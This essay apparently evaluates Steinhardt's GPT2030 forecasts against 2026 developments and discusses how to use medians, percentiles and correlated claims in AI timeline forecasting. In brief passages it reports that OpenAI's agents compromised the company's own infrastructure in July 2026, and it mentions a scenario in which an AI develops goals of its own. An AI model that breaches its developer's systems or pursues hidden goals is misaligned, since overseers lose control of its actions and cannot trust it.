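The claim about 2,500 years of learning in a day comes from multiplying a million copies by one day each, which is actually about 2,700 years. It assumes that what a million copies pick up from separate conversations is comparable to what a person learns over a long life. A reader objected in 2023 that human learners look for gaps in their knowledge and follow one question for years, while a model serving customers only sees what they happen to ask. People also tend to ask for things they expect the model to do well. Without a test of how much a model has learned, no result in 2030 could show whether the number was right.

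The prediction about unfamiliar data has a similar problem, because Steinhardt did not say how much of this data a model must be trained on to count. A model trained on a small amount of protein data might qualify without having any of the unusual insight that made the prediction interesting.

The Ferrari question is much better, because it describes a definite task and has a probability. It remains open until 2030.

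### How long a system works before it needs correction

Steinhardt guessed that GPT2030 could do several days of uncorrected work, and OpenAI already claims something that sounds similar. On 6 September 2026, it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

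OpenAI's definition covers the length of the task, whereas Steinhardt was guessing at the time between corrections. By OpenAI's count, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. An intern that finishes a three-day task with a correction every few hours meets the company's definition but works for much less time between corrections than Steinhardt guessed.

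OpenAI's November update allows a closer comparison, because it gives the share of tasks that agents completed on their own. Suppose that the need for a correction arises at a constant rate. The share of tasks finished without one is then

success rate = e^(−*t*/*τ*)

where *t* is the length of the task and *τ* is the average amount of work between corrections. Agents succeeded alone at 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. Taking 5.7 hours as a typical length gives a *τ* of 5.4 hours. The following table compares this with the two time horizons implied by the same data, and extends each trend to 24 hours, which is three working days.

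| Measure | March 2026 | October 2026 | Reaches 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work between corrections, from 2 to 4 hour tasks | 1.9 hours | 3.6 hours | mid-2028 |
| Work between corrections, from 4 to 8 hour tasks | 2.8 hours | 5.4 hours | early 2028 |
| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | early 2028 |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | end of 2036 |

The first two rows are closest to Steinhardt's wording, and they suggest that his median was about two years too late. But a user who needs an 80% success rate would have to wait until well after 2030. The forecast gave neither a success rate nor a range, so it is too vague to be judged clearly right or wrong. Adding "half the time" to it would have removed most of this vagueness.

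The dates are rough because each trend has only two points. According to Infobae, OpenAI also warned that part of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate. The trend is too steep if they have learned to avoid tasks that agents fail, and too shallow if they now delegate harder work.

In a 2023 comment on Steinhardt's post, Kokotajlo predicted a much more sudden change. He expected that once a system could work reliably for a day across many kinds of task, what it had learned would carry over and it would soon manage tasks lasting weeks, months and years. The data slightly support this. If the rate of corrections were constant, a 46% success rate on the shorter tasks would imply 21% on tasks twice as long, but the actual rate was 35%. But researchers may delegate a long task only when it is unusually clear, and no system has yet reached the day of reliable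 work at which he expected the jump.

Another reader doubted that skill was the main limit. A human employee could work for weeks without seeing a manager, but would gradually lose track of what the manager wanted. If the same is true of AI agents, people will keep stepping in even after the agents stop making mistakes.

Steinhardt expected this need for oversight to limit what the systems could achieve, and it does seem to. By mid-October, more than a tenth of OpenAI's researchers were running at least 16 agents at once. If each agent works at human speed and needs correcting every 5.4 hours, someone running 16 of them has to make a correction every 20 minutes. At five times human speed, it would be every four minutes.

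### Machine learning research

Steinhardt predicted that GPT2030 would run experiments independently and produce the plots and write-ups, while graduate students and research scientists gave direction and judged the results. OpenAI's September account describes nearly the same division of work, more than four years before the end of 2030. OpenAI staff set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a minimal part of what the agents wrote.

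Agents do less than the projection predicted. They monitor training runs well but still fail at most attempts to launch one, so "independently" is too strong. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company had also acquired much more computing power, so it is hard to tell how much the agents contributed. The evidence on write-ups is mainly anecdotal. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by thezvi, found Google's newest models excellent at running an experiment and presenting a useful analysis, and some of their suggestions for further work were new to her.

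Steinhardt also thought that a graduate student in 2030 might have the resources of a professor with several strong students in 2023. More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers already had that many helpers by mid-October, running four or more agents at once. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. That trade was hypothetical, though, and the researchers still rated the agents below themselves at choosing promising directions.

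According to Infobae, OpenAI's pretraining researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people.

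These recollections come from people inside one company, who might overrate themselves or their product. But the account at Anthropic is similar. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, staff there told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

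METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot experiment that doesn't rely on anyone's impressions. Researchers randomly gave participants one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and eight hours of working time to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Success could be measured by timing the script, which suits AI systems, so we should expect smaller gains on work that needs more judgement.

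Steinhardt seems to have described the arrangement correctly but dated it too late, and his description may be too modest for 2030. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, still under human supervision. The company could easily miss this target, but Steinhardt expected people to still be providing the direction for almost three years after that date.

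### Kokotajlo's objection about timing

Kokotajlo also found a tension within the forecast. If GPT2030 would greatly speed up AI research, then the systems of 2027 should already speed it up substantially, and systems with GPT2030's abilities would arrive before 2030. Steinhardt had listed faster research as a consequence of his forecast, but had not moved the date earlier to account for it.

The first step happened slightly early. METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October 2026, probably mostly because of AI. How much sooner GPT2030 would arrive depends on the size of the speed-up and on whether other companies share it. If progress at the old pace would have reached Steinhardt's median at the end of 2030, and a constant speed-up began in October 2025, doubling the pace would bring the date forward to mid-2028. A speed-up of 1.3 times, METR's lower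 figure, would bring it forward only to the autumn of 2029.

OpenAI's data suggest a smaller effect. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that the company's models have gained 16.4 points a year on its internal version of Epoch AI's capability index since August 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for leading models since late 2024 is 14 points a year. If the entire 17% difference were acceleration, it would bring GPT2030 forward only to spring 2030. The two figures cover different models and periods, so even that much acceleration is uncertain.

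The early results in mathematics support Kokotajlo less than they seem to. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, before the acceleration that METR measured. Earlier help from AI may have contributed a little, but the main reason this came earlier than forecast must be that forecasters had underestimated the ordinary rate of progress. Both causes could have contributed to the later achievements. Kokotajlo was right about an effect that Steinhardt left out, but Steinhardt's forecast would probably have been too slow even without that effect.

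### What a reader who prepared for the median would have got right

Someone who took the list seriously in 2023 would have made several good decisions. They would have expected mathematics to change before most other research, and might have built better tools for checking proofs. They would also have trained researchers to direct and check the work of many agents, and treated AI hacking as a serious risk. Institutions that waited are now improvising. The Clay Mathematics Institute, for example, has not decided whether to award Alpöge its $1 million prize for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and its president told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

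Readers who relied on the projection would have been most wrong about the schedule. A plan due to be ready in 2030 would have come more than four years after the first AI gold medal and more than three years after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Plans for hacking would also have had a gap, because Steinhardt's section on risks dealt with people misusing the systems. Kokotajlo complained in the same comment that it left out systems acting against their developers' wishes. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents compromised its infrastructure, and a reader who had prepared only for criminals with powerful tools would not have been prepared for that.

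## Why is a median useful if it will probably be wrong?

A forecast can be wrong because it misses the exact value or because it leads someone to make a bad decision. Almost every forecast of a quantity such as speed or computing power is wrong in the first sense. Even if Steinhardt's range for years of work in 2030 described his uncertainty perfectly, the lognormal curve that fits it would give about a 3% chance that the true figure lies within 10% of the median, and only a 23% chance that it lies within a factor of two.

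How much an error in the median matters depends on the decision. A university redesigning a four-year mathematics degree would probably make the same choice whether it expected AI to prove new theorems in 2027 or 2029, so a median that is off by two years does it no harm. The same two-year error could leave a ministry badly unprepared in 2028 if it read a median of 2030 as the first year in which anything can happen.

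### What the median minimises

Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone is equally likely to arrive in 2027, 2028, 2030, 2036 or 2060, and has to name one year.

| Year named | Distance from each possible year | Average error in years |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1, 0, 2, 8, 32 | 8.6 |
| 2030 (the median) | 3, 2, 0, 6, 30 | 8.2 |
| 2036 (roughly the mean) | 9, 8, 6, 0, 24 | 9.4 |

The median has the smallest average error. Moving the guess from 2030 to 2031 would bring it a year closer to two of the possible dates and a year further from the other three. Moving it to 2029 would also bring it closer to two dates and further from three. In general, the average error falls whenever the forecaster moves the guess towards the side with more probability, so the error is smallest at the point with equal probability on both sides.

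The mean minimises the squared error instead. Squaring makes a 30-year miss count 100 times as much as a 3-year miss, so the distant date pulls the mean towards it. If the last date were 2160 rather than 2060, the mean would move from 2036 to 2056, but the median would stay at 2030.

If the last possibility is "never", there is no finite mean, but the median is still 2030. A median date exists as long as the chance of "never" is below 50%. The expected absolute error, however, is infinite for every guess. The forecaster can make it finite by choosing a cutoff and counting anything later, including "never", as if it happened at the cutoff. A cutoff of 2100 gives a mean of 2044 and a cutoff of 2200 gives a mean of 2064, but the median is 2030 with either.

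A median doesn't depend on how long a forecast's upper tail is, which is a practical advantage for AI forecasts because that tail is often very long. Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast for AI that matches top experts has a median of 2030, but its 90th percentile is given only as "after 2050", so nobody could calculate a mean from it.

### Acting without a number

People who refuse to state a number still act as though they had one. In AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school. A law degree is expensive up front and pays off over a whole career. An applicant who dismisses advanced AI as speculative is in effect assuming it is far away, while one who avoids every costly commitment because the future is uncertain is assuming it may be close.

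Lifland would rather guess, say, a 10% chance that advanced AI arrives during the degree, and then ask whether the degree is still worth it. At 10%, it is worth it unless the regret if AI arrives would be more than nine times the benefit if it doesn't.

Calling the future "extremely uncertain" is not enough, because the phrase fits very different forecasts. Lifland points out that it could mean an equal chance of arrival in each of the next thousand years, which implies a 0.5% chance in the next five. Ord, who also considers himself very uncertain, puts the chance at about 20%, forty times higher. Most people who don't state a forecast probably assume little change, since Steinhardt thinks that people make zeroth-order forecasts without noticing.

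A stated median also gives critics something definite to dispute. In August 2026, AI Futures Project published a simple way to date the automated coder, the AI that a leading company would keep over its human programmers. It starts from *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programming, and assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which leads to May 2028. (His published median, November 2027, was earlier partly because he also used a fuller model in which progress speeds up.)

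Anyone who disagrees can change an input and see how the date moves. Kokotajlo considers 1.04 roughly the lowest plausible value for the current uplift, and starting there would move the date to April 2030. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, would move it to November 2027. Both sides then know they need better evidence on how much AI helps programmers now.

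Readers can also see how a stated median changes. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and it moved earlier again in August. A median can also change with no new evidence except the passing of time. In early 2026, Kokotajlo gave AI that matches top experts a 28% chance of arriving before the US presidential term ends in January 2029 and a 63% chance of arriving before January 2033. If the current term ends without such AI, the remaining 72% becomes the whole distribution, and its midpoint is the old 64th percentile. His median would move from 2030 to early 2033 without any change in his views, but someone who had heard only "2030" might think he had backed away from his forecast.

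The last practical reason is that preparation takes years. When Ord met the researcher Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was still trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Work like this has to begin long before anyone can be sure it will be needed. Steinhardt argues for being surprised early for the same reason, since it is too late to start a field once a system is "already being rolled out".

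### When to prepare for an earlier date

The median is the best date to plan for only if being late and being early are equally costly. Let *a* be the cost of each year of being ready too soon, and *b* the cost of each year of being unprepared after the milestone arrives. A planner who intends to be ready by date *d* considers waiting a little longer. If the milestone arrives after *d*, each extra year of waiting saves *a*. If it arrives before *d*, each extra year costs *b*. Writing *p* for the probability that it arrives before *d*, waiting pays as long as

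*a* × (1 − *p*) > *b* × *p*

The best date is where the two sides are equal:

*p* = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

If a year of being unprepared is nine times as bad as a year of preparing too soon, *p* is 1/10, so the date to prepare for is the 10th percentile. In the example with five equally likely years, being ready in 2027 would on average be as bad as preparing 9.2 years too soon. Being ready by the median of 2030 would on average be as bad as preparing 16.2 years too soon.

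The next table applies the rule to Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution.

| Cost of a year unprepared (a year too soon costs 1) | Percentile to prepare for | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10th | 2027 |
| 2.6 | 28th | January 2029 |
| 1 | 50th | 2030 |
| 0.6 | 63rd | January 2033 |
| 0.3 | 76th | January 2037 |
| 0.11 | 90th | after 2050 |

The same forecast can therefore justify being ready in 2027 or waiting until after 2050, depending on how bad it would be to prepare too early or too late. A government that needs emergency powers over a dangerous AI system is near the top of the table. A company that risks buying expensive equipment too early, and could easily buy it later, is nearer the bottom.

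The rule also makes some disagreements about medians less important. Ord's median is eight years later than Kokotajlo's, but his 10th percentile, about 2029, is only two years later. The medians that Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland gave for the automated coder in August 2026 span 26 months, but their 10th percentiles span only five months. If they agreed that being late is nine times as bad as being early, they would prepare on nearly the same schedule.

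Planners should be careful with a published 10th percentile, however, because forecasters' ranges are often too narrow. If 20% of outcomes come before that date, it suits a planner for whom being late is four times as bad as being early. A planner for whom being late is nine times as bad should be ready sooner.

The planner may also be unable to get ready in time. A five-year programme that starts at the end of 2026 finishes at the end of 2031, and both Kokotajlo and Ord put the chance of arrival by then well above 10%. At a ratio of nine, the planner should start the programme at once and look for quicker measures to rely on until it finishes.

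The calculation assumes that each year of delay is equally bad. Some projects lose all their value if they finish late, and for those the relevant number is the chance of finishing in time. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time even after accounting for the possibility of early AI.

### Ord's case against planning on one number

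In his essay for Forethought, Ord objects to summarizing a distribution like Kokotajlo's with any single number. He points out that the curve's only real feature is its peak in 2028, and Kokotajlo thinks the milestone will probably not arrive by then. The median is at an unremarkable point on the slope. Ord would rather have a policymaker conclude that the forecaster has "no idea when it will happen", and that it could be next year or six presidential terms away.

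His strongest argument is that a single date can mislead people who are choosing between different kinds of plan. Kokotajlo's forecast gives a 28% chance that the AI arrives in the current presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. Suppose a funder is considering an emergency plan that helps only if the AI arrives before January 2029, and a training programme that helps only if it arrives after January 2033. A funder who assumed it would arrive in 2030 would reject both. But the plan has a 28% chance of being useful and the programme has a 37% chance, so both might be well worth the money.

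The date also affects what people should prepare for. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, Ord expects the president, companies and technology to be much the same as today. By 2035, a financial crash might have removed the leading AI companies, and China might have built a strong chip industry of its own or invaded Taiwan. A plan designed around today's companies could then fail even if it were ready years in advance.

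This objection also applies to the 10th percentile. The cost rule gives the best date for one kind of preparation, but it doesn't show how to divide a budget between several kinds. To do that, a planner needs the probability of each period in which a different plan would work.

Ord also warns that a named year can pass without incident and discredit the forecaster. The AI Futures Project has had a similar problem. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*, the group complains that several newspapers, including the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post*, compared the year it had previously considered most likely with its new medians. This made the change in its forecasts look larger than it was. The group admits that it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently.

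The objection shows that planners shouldn't rely on the median alone, but not that forecasters should stop publishing it. Ord's own argument depends on numbers. He expects many ministers to treat uncertainty as permission to believe whichever date they like, and compares them to a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year because experts also find it credible that it won't. The mayor needs to hear the 20% figure, because hearing only that experts have no idea when the volcano will erupt would make it easier to do nothing. Publishing the median with the 10th and 90th percentiles avoids that problem and still shows how broad the distribution is.

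### A weak model and its median

Ord takes the distribution as given and objects to compressing it. In June 2025, titotal, a pseudonymous physicist, criticized the calculations behind one such distribution, which came from the timelines model that the AI Futures Project had released with *AI 2027* two months earlier. The model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler version of the model extended METR's trend in time horizons.

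titotal argued that nobody should base life decisions on a model without strong theoretical reasons behind it or tests against past data, and that this one had neither. Its graphs, appendices and computer code could still persuade a casual reader that the result was rigorous. titotal declined to offer a rival forecast, on the grounds that precise dates would "only cement overconfidence".

One dispute was about *superexponential* growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. The group published an illustrative curve in which each doubling was meant to take 15% less time. If the first takes 4.5 months, which was the model's median, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

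4.5 + 4.5 × 0.85 + 4.5 × 0.85² + … = 4.5 / 0.15 = 30 months

The time horizon becomes infinite after two and a half years, whether it starts at one minute or one week. The choice of curve therefore largely determines the date, and little data supported that choice.

Another fault was a coding error. In the model, AI was speeding up research by a factor of 1.1, and a superhuman coder would speed it up by a factor of 8.5. For the halfway point, the code took the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.1. The authors had meant to take the geometric mean of only the extra speed, 0.1 and 7.5, which is about 0.9 and gives a total factor of 1.9. When titotal ran the faulty version backwards, the factor for earlier years fell below 1, which would mean that AI tools had once slowed researchers down.

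Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded many points in their reply for AI Futures Project. Correcting the coding error alone moved the median nine months later. That fix and the other corrections suggested by titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson, plus a few from the authors, changed the time-horizon version with Lifland's inputs as follows.

| | Original model | After corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Median for a superhuman coder | August 2027 | November 2029 |
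| Wait from the model's release | 28 months | 55 months |
| Chance of arrival by the end of 2027 | about 55% | about 30% |

The forecasters paid each critic $500 and apologised for sharing a graph that the model had not produced. They also agreed that the model's ranges were still somewhat too narrow, and added a notice that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

They defended superexponential growth and said it deserved more than the 45% probability they had originally given it. They reasoned that an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which it could reach with finite computation only if growth became faster than exponential. This is a reasonable argument that doublings must eventually speed up if AI is to become that capable. But it gives little guidance on when the speed-up starts or whether each doubling takes 15% less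 time than the one before, and the projected date depends on both.

Their broader defence was that forecasters without a model have only intuition, and that intuition with a model is better. They said large corrections are normal in this field, and mentioned that fixing an error in Davidson's model had moved its median for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030. This example supports titotal's criticism at least as much as their defence. If one mistake can move a median by a decade, readers should give any single model's median much less weight than its graphs suggest.

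Lifland had allowed for this. He expected the group's preferred model to have faults that nobody had found yet, so his personal median for the superhuman coder was 2030, while the model's was December 2028. In August 2026, he wrote for AI Futures Project that 2030 looked more right. Halstead made a similar adjustment to the forecast from the group's newer model, lowering the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

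The original model's median of August 2027 might still turn out to be closer than the corrected one. Kokotajlo's August 2026 median for the automated coder, a similar but somewhat less demanding milestone, was November 2027. If a superhuman coder arrives by the end of 2027, the original median will have been closer by luck, even though the code behind it was wrong.

A reply by another reader, *The practical value of flawed models*, praises titotal's technical work but finds the philosophical conclusions overconfident. That seems right, because titotal showed that the model was weak, but not that people would decide better without one. titotal advised choosing plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty. The model's authors agreed, but added that this is hard to do without some probabilities, because a plan that is robust to AI arriving in 2060 may fail if it arrives in 2028.

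### When a rough number is worse than none

A rough number does the most harm when it changes a decision that is hard to reverse. Suppose the law school applicant believes that a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would make her degree worthless, and that she would then regret enrolling as much as she would otherwise benefit from it. She should enrol if the chance of such a coder by then is below 50%. She would have decided against it at the original model's 55%, but not at the corrected 30%. If she had already been planning to enrol, she would have been better off without the original forecast.

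The same errors would have mattered much less to a government for which being late is nine times as bad as being early. Both 55% and 30% are far above its 10% threshold, so it should have aimed to be ready before the end of 2027 with either estimate. A rough number is also fairly safe for low-stakes decisions, such as whether to spend a week learning to use AI tools.

An elaborate method can make a guess more harmful by hiding that it is a guess. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated when the automated coder would arrive using three methods, based on time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue, and got nearly the same date each time. This made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident, but he had supplied his own guesses for the inputs to all three, and the group acknowledged that its members might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Readers who mistook the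 agreement for three independent confirmations would have been better off with a plain statement of what he believed.

A number is hardest to justify when nobody can ever check it. The AI Futures Project's authors say their median was wrong, but critics could find the errors and the authors could correct them. Nobody can check or correct Steinhardt's figure of 2,500 years of learning in a day.

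## Can several medians be combined into one picture of 2030?

A median describes one quantity at a time. Steinhardt's list has five properties, and a reader who combines them imagines a single system that has all five. Even if each property had exactly a 50% chance of holding, the chance of all five holding together would be much lower.

### The probability that a whole list comes true

Suppose that a claim about a quantity such as speed counts as true if the outcome is at least as high as the median. If five such claims are unrelated, the probability that all of them are true is

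0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 3%

Making each claim more cautious can still leave the combined picture likely to be wrong somewhere. Five independent claims that each have an 80% chance of being true have only about a 33% chance of all being true.

Claims about AI progress are related, however, because they depend on the same chips, money and research. Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each claim has an 80% chance of being true if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. Each claim still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all five are true is now about 16%, almost all of it from the case where progress is fast.

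The next table gives the result for different correlations, assuming that the underlying quantities follow bell curves and that every pair has the same correlation.

| Correlation | All five true, at 50% each | All five true, at 80% each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 51% |
| 0.8 | 29% | 63% |
| 1 | 50% | 80% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the probability that *n* claims are all true, when each has a 50% chance, is exactly 1/(*n* + 1). Whatever the correlation, the probability that every claim in a list is true can never be higher than the probability of the least likely claim.

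On average, we should expect 2.5 of the five claims to be true, whether or not they are correlated. If they are unrelated, two or three will be true about five eighths of the time. If they are strongly correlated, often either all or none will be true. At a correlation of 0.5, there is a 17% chance that all five are false.

Correlation between the five properties makes it more likely that all of them hold, but it makes Steinhardt's more modest claim, that the 2030 system will not be "GPT-4 but a bit better", less likely. If one of the properties is enough to make that claim true, its probability is 97% when the properties are unrelated and 83% when their correlation is 0.5.

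### How Steinhardt's properties depend on each other

Part of the dependence arises because Steinhardt calculates one estimate from another. He gets the number of copies that can learn in parallel by dividing 1.8 million years of work by the length of the training run, at most 1.2 years. This gives 1.5 million copies at human speed, and 2,500 years of learning a day needs only about a million. If the estimate for years of work is met, there will be enough copies for the learning estimate too, so the learning estimate adds little risk beyond the doubt about whether copies learn as people do. The calculation needs only the years of work, because that figure already takes speed into account, although *How much is 1.8 million years of work?*, a commentary on the forecast, describes the learning claim as "basically a function of" speed and the number of copies.

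Other properties trade off against each other. An operator can raise the speed from 5 to 125 times human speed, but total output then falls by a factor of five, from 1.8 million years of work to 360,000. That is just below the bottom of Steinhardt's 50% range. A picture of 2030 therefore can't combine the 125-times speed with the median amount of work from the same chips.

A shortage of text would push developers towards unfamiliar kinds of data, which would make Steinhardt's fifth property more likely. But it would also slow the growth of training data, and the years of work depend on how much data a developer uses.

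If we treat learning and years of work as one claim, the list has four claims. If each has a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is 6% if they are independent and 20% if they have a correlation of 0.5. The real figure could be higher, because Steinhardt wrote that GPT2030 "will likely" be superhuman at some tasks, which suggests a probability above 50% for that claim. It could also be lower, because being superhuman at coding, hacking and mathematics is three claims. He didn't give a probability for the list as a whole.

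Few decisions depend on every forecast in the list. Steinhardt's expectation that AI will transform mathematics depends on skill and many copies. His concern about cyberattacks depends on programming ability, speed and copies, and his concern about manipulation depends mostly on parallel learning. A mathematics department can prepare for AI that transforms mathematics without knowing whether the system will be trained on brain scans. At a correlation of 0.5, two 50% claims are both true a third of the time, which is often enough to justify a good deal of preparation.

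### Median inputs and median outputs

The same problem can arise within a single forecast. Suppose that AI systems need 5, 10 or 20 more doublings of some ability to reach a milestone, and that each doubling takes 3, 4 or 12 months. If all the values are equally likely and the two inputs are unrelated, there are nine equally likely waiting times, in months:

| | 3 months per doubling | 4 months per doubling | 12 months per doubling |
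|---|---|---|---|
| 5 doublings | 15 | 20 | 60 |
| 10 doublings | 30 | 40 | 120 |
| 20 doublings | 60 | 80 | 240 |

The median inputs, 10 doublings and 4 months per doubling, give a wait of 40 months. But the nine waiting times, in order, are 15, 20, 30, 40, 60, 60, 80, 120 and 240 months, so the median wait is 60 months. A forecaster who used the median inputs would name a date 40 months away, and the chance that the wait is over by then is only 44%.

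The difference arises because the doubling times are lopsided, with the slow value three times the median and the fast one only a quarter below it. If the doubling times were 2, 4 and 8 months, the median waiting time would be 40 months, the same as with median inputs. In general, multiplying the medians of unrelated inputs gives the median of their product if each input is as likely to be above its median by any given factor as below it by the same factor. Lognormal inputs meet this condition.

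When a forecaster adds inputs, adding their medians can give the wrong median for the total, even if the inputs are lognormal. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published with *AI 2027*, describes a model of this kind. The model starts when AI systems nearly reach the maximum score on RE-Bench, the test of machine learning research. It then adds the time needed to close seven gaps in ability between those systems and a superhuman coder, such as working with very large programs or without ready-made tests.

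Lifland's medians for the seven gaps add up to 42.5 months at the 2024 rate of progress. His median for learning to work without ready-made feedback was 6 months, with an 80% range of 0.8 to 45 months. The top of that range is 39 months above the median, while the bottom is only about 5 months below it. If the times for the seven gaps were independent, there would be a 52% chance that at least one took longer than its 90th percentile. The median total would therefore be more than 42.5 months.

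Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that the gaps were positively correlated, since if one is hard for an AI, others probably will be too. The correlation brings the median total closer to the sum of the medians. If all seven gaps always turned out long or short together, the two would be equal.

### Three dates from one forecast

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, distinguishes three summary dates. The group's models use *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer picks a random value for every input, calculates when the milestone arrives, and repeats this many times.

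- The **modal year** is the single year in which the milestone is most likely to arrive.
- The **median arrival date** is the date by which half of the simulated runs have reached it.
- The **arrival date with median parameters** comes from one run with every input set to its median.

The most likely year for an AI milestone (the mode) usually comes before the median because the milestone cannot arrive earlier than now but could arrive many decades later. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Lifland gave a 10th percentile of mid-2027, a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085 for the automated coder. His forecast averages 8% a year over the five years before the median and less than 1% a year over the more than 52 years after it, so his most likely year was almost certainly before 2032. Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top experts had a similar shape, with a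 mode of 2028 and a median of 2030.

The date with median parameters is the date a calculation gives when every input is set to its median. It can be earlier or later than the median date, depending on which way the inputs are skewed. A forecaster's overall judgement has a mode and a median but no date with median parameters, because it has no inputs to set. Kokotajlo's August 2026 estimate of May 2028 came from setting three inputs about how much AI helps programmers to their medians, so it was never meant to equal his median date.

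The newspapers that exaggerated the group's change of mind had compared the modal year in April 2025, which was 2027, with the new model's date with median parameters that December, which was 2032. That comparison suggests a delay of five years. The old model's date with median parameters was 2027 to 2028, so the like-for-like change in the model was four or five years. But Lifland's overall median moved by only about two and a half years, from 2030 to mid-2032, for slightly different milestones. He had already allowed for faults in the old model, so correcting them changed his view less.

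### Why *AI 2027* takes place in 2027

The forecasts that accompanied the scenario in April 2025 gave several medians for a superhuman coder, shown here with their 80% ranges.

| Forecaster | Time-horizon model | RE-Bench and gaps model | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Jurkovic | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) |
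| Forecasters from the company FutureSearch | none | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

All the overall medians were later than 2027, but according to Lifland and Jurkovic, 2027 was one of the most likely years in every model.

*AI 2027* is set in 2027 partly because that was Kokotajlo's median for advanced AI when work on the first draft began in January 2024. He moved his median to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. By then the team had spent over a year on the story, and moving every event would have taken a lot more work, as one of the authors explained in a reply to *Comments on AI 2027*. According to the same reply, all the authors still considered 2027 roughly the most likely year for a superhuman coder. Each gave it at least about a 20% chance of arriving by then, and Kokotajlo gave it nearly 50%.

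*Comments on AI 2027* called the scenario's title "very odd" because the forecasters' own medians were 2028, 2030 and 2033. It argued that if those medians were right, events would discredit the warning just before people needed it. One of the scenario's authors replied that the 2033 median and one of the 2028 medians came from forecasters who had not written the scenario, but sympathised with the worry about credibility and thought that perhaps they should have chosen a later date. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note near the top of *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later.

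A broader defence is that a scenario can use any date well inside the distribution, perhaps between the 15th and 85th percentiles, as long as its authors say what the date represents. Readers can still learn from a story about 2027 if the events happen in 2030, and a warning about an early date may be more useful than one about the median.

By this standard, 2027 was a reasonable year for the superhuman coder, but it is harder to defend for the rest of the scenario, in which *superintelligence*, AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task, arrives within about a year of the superhuman coder. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder that quickly. Multiplying this by his minimum of 20% for a superhuman coder by 2027 gives a 6% chance of both. This figure mixes forecasts from different dates, and it would be higher if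 an early coder made a fast transition more likely. It still suggests that the scenario's overall pace was well outside the middle of at least one author's distribution.

The critic was right about the title, because many people see it without seeing any of the medians. It is too early to say whether events will discredit the warning. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that real progress was at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

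### What a scenario can do

A list of medians doesn't show which events happen together or which cause others. In a scenario, every event has to fit with those before it. In *AI 2027*, AI systems come close to automating coding, so China steals the leading company's model. The theft narrows the American lead, which makes it harder for the company to slow down when it finds signs that its AI has goals of its own. A reader who doesn't believe the theft would happen can see which later events depend on it.

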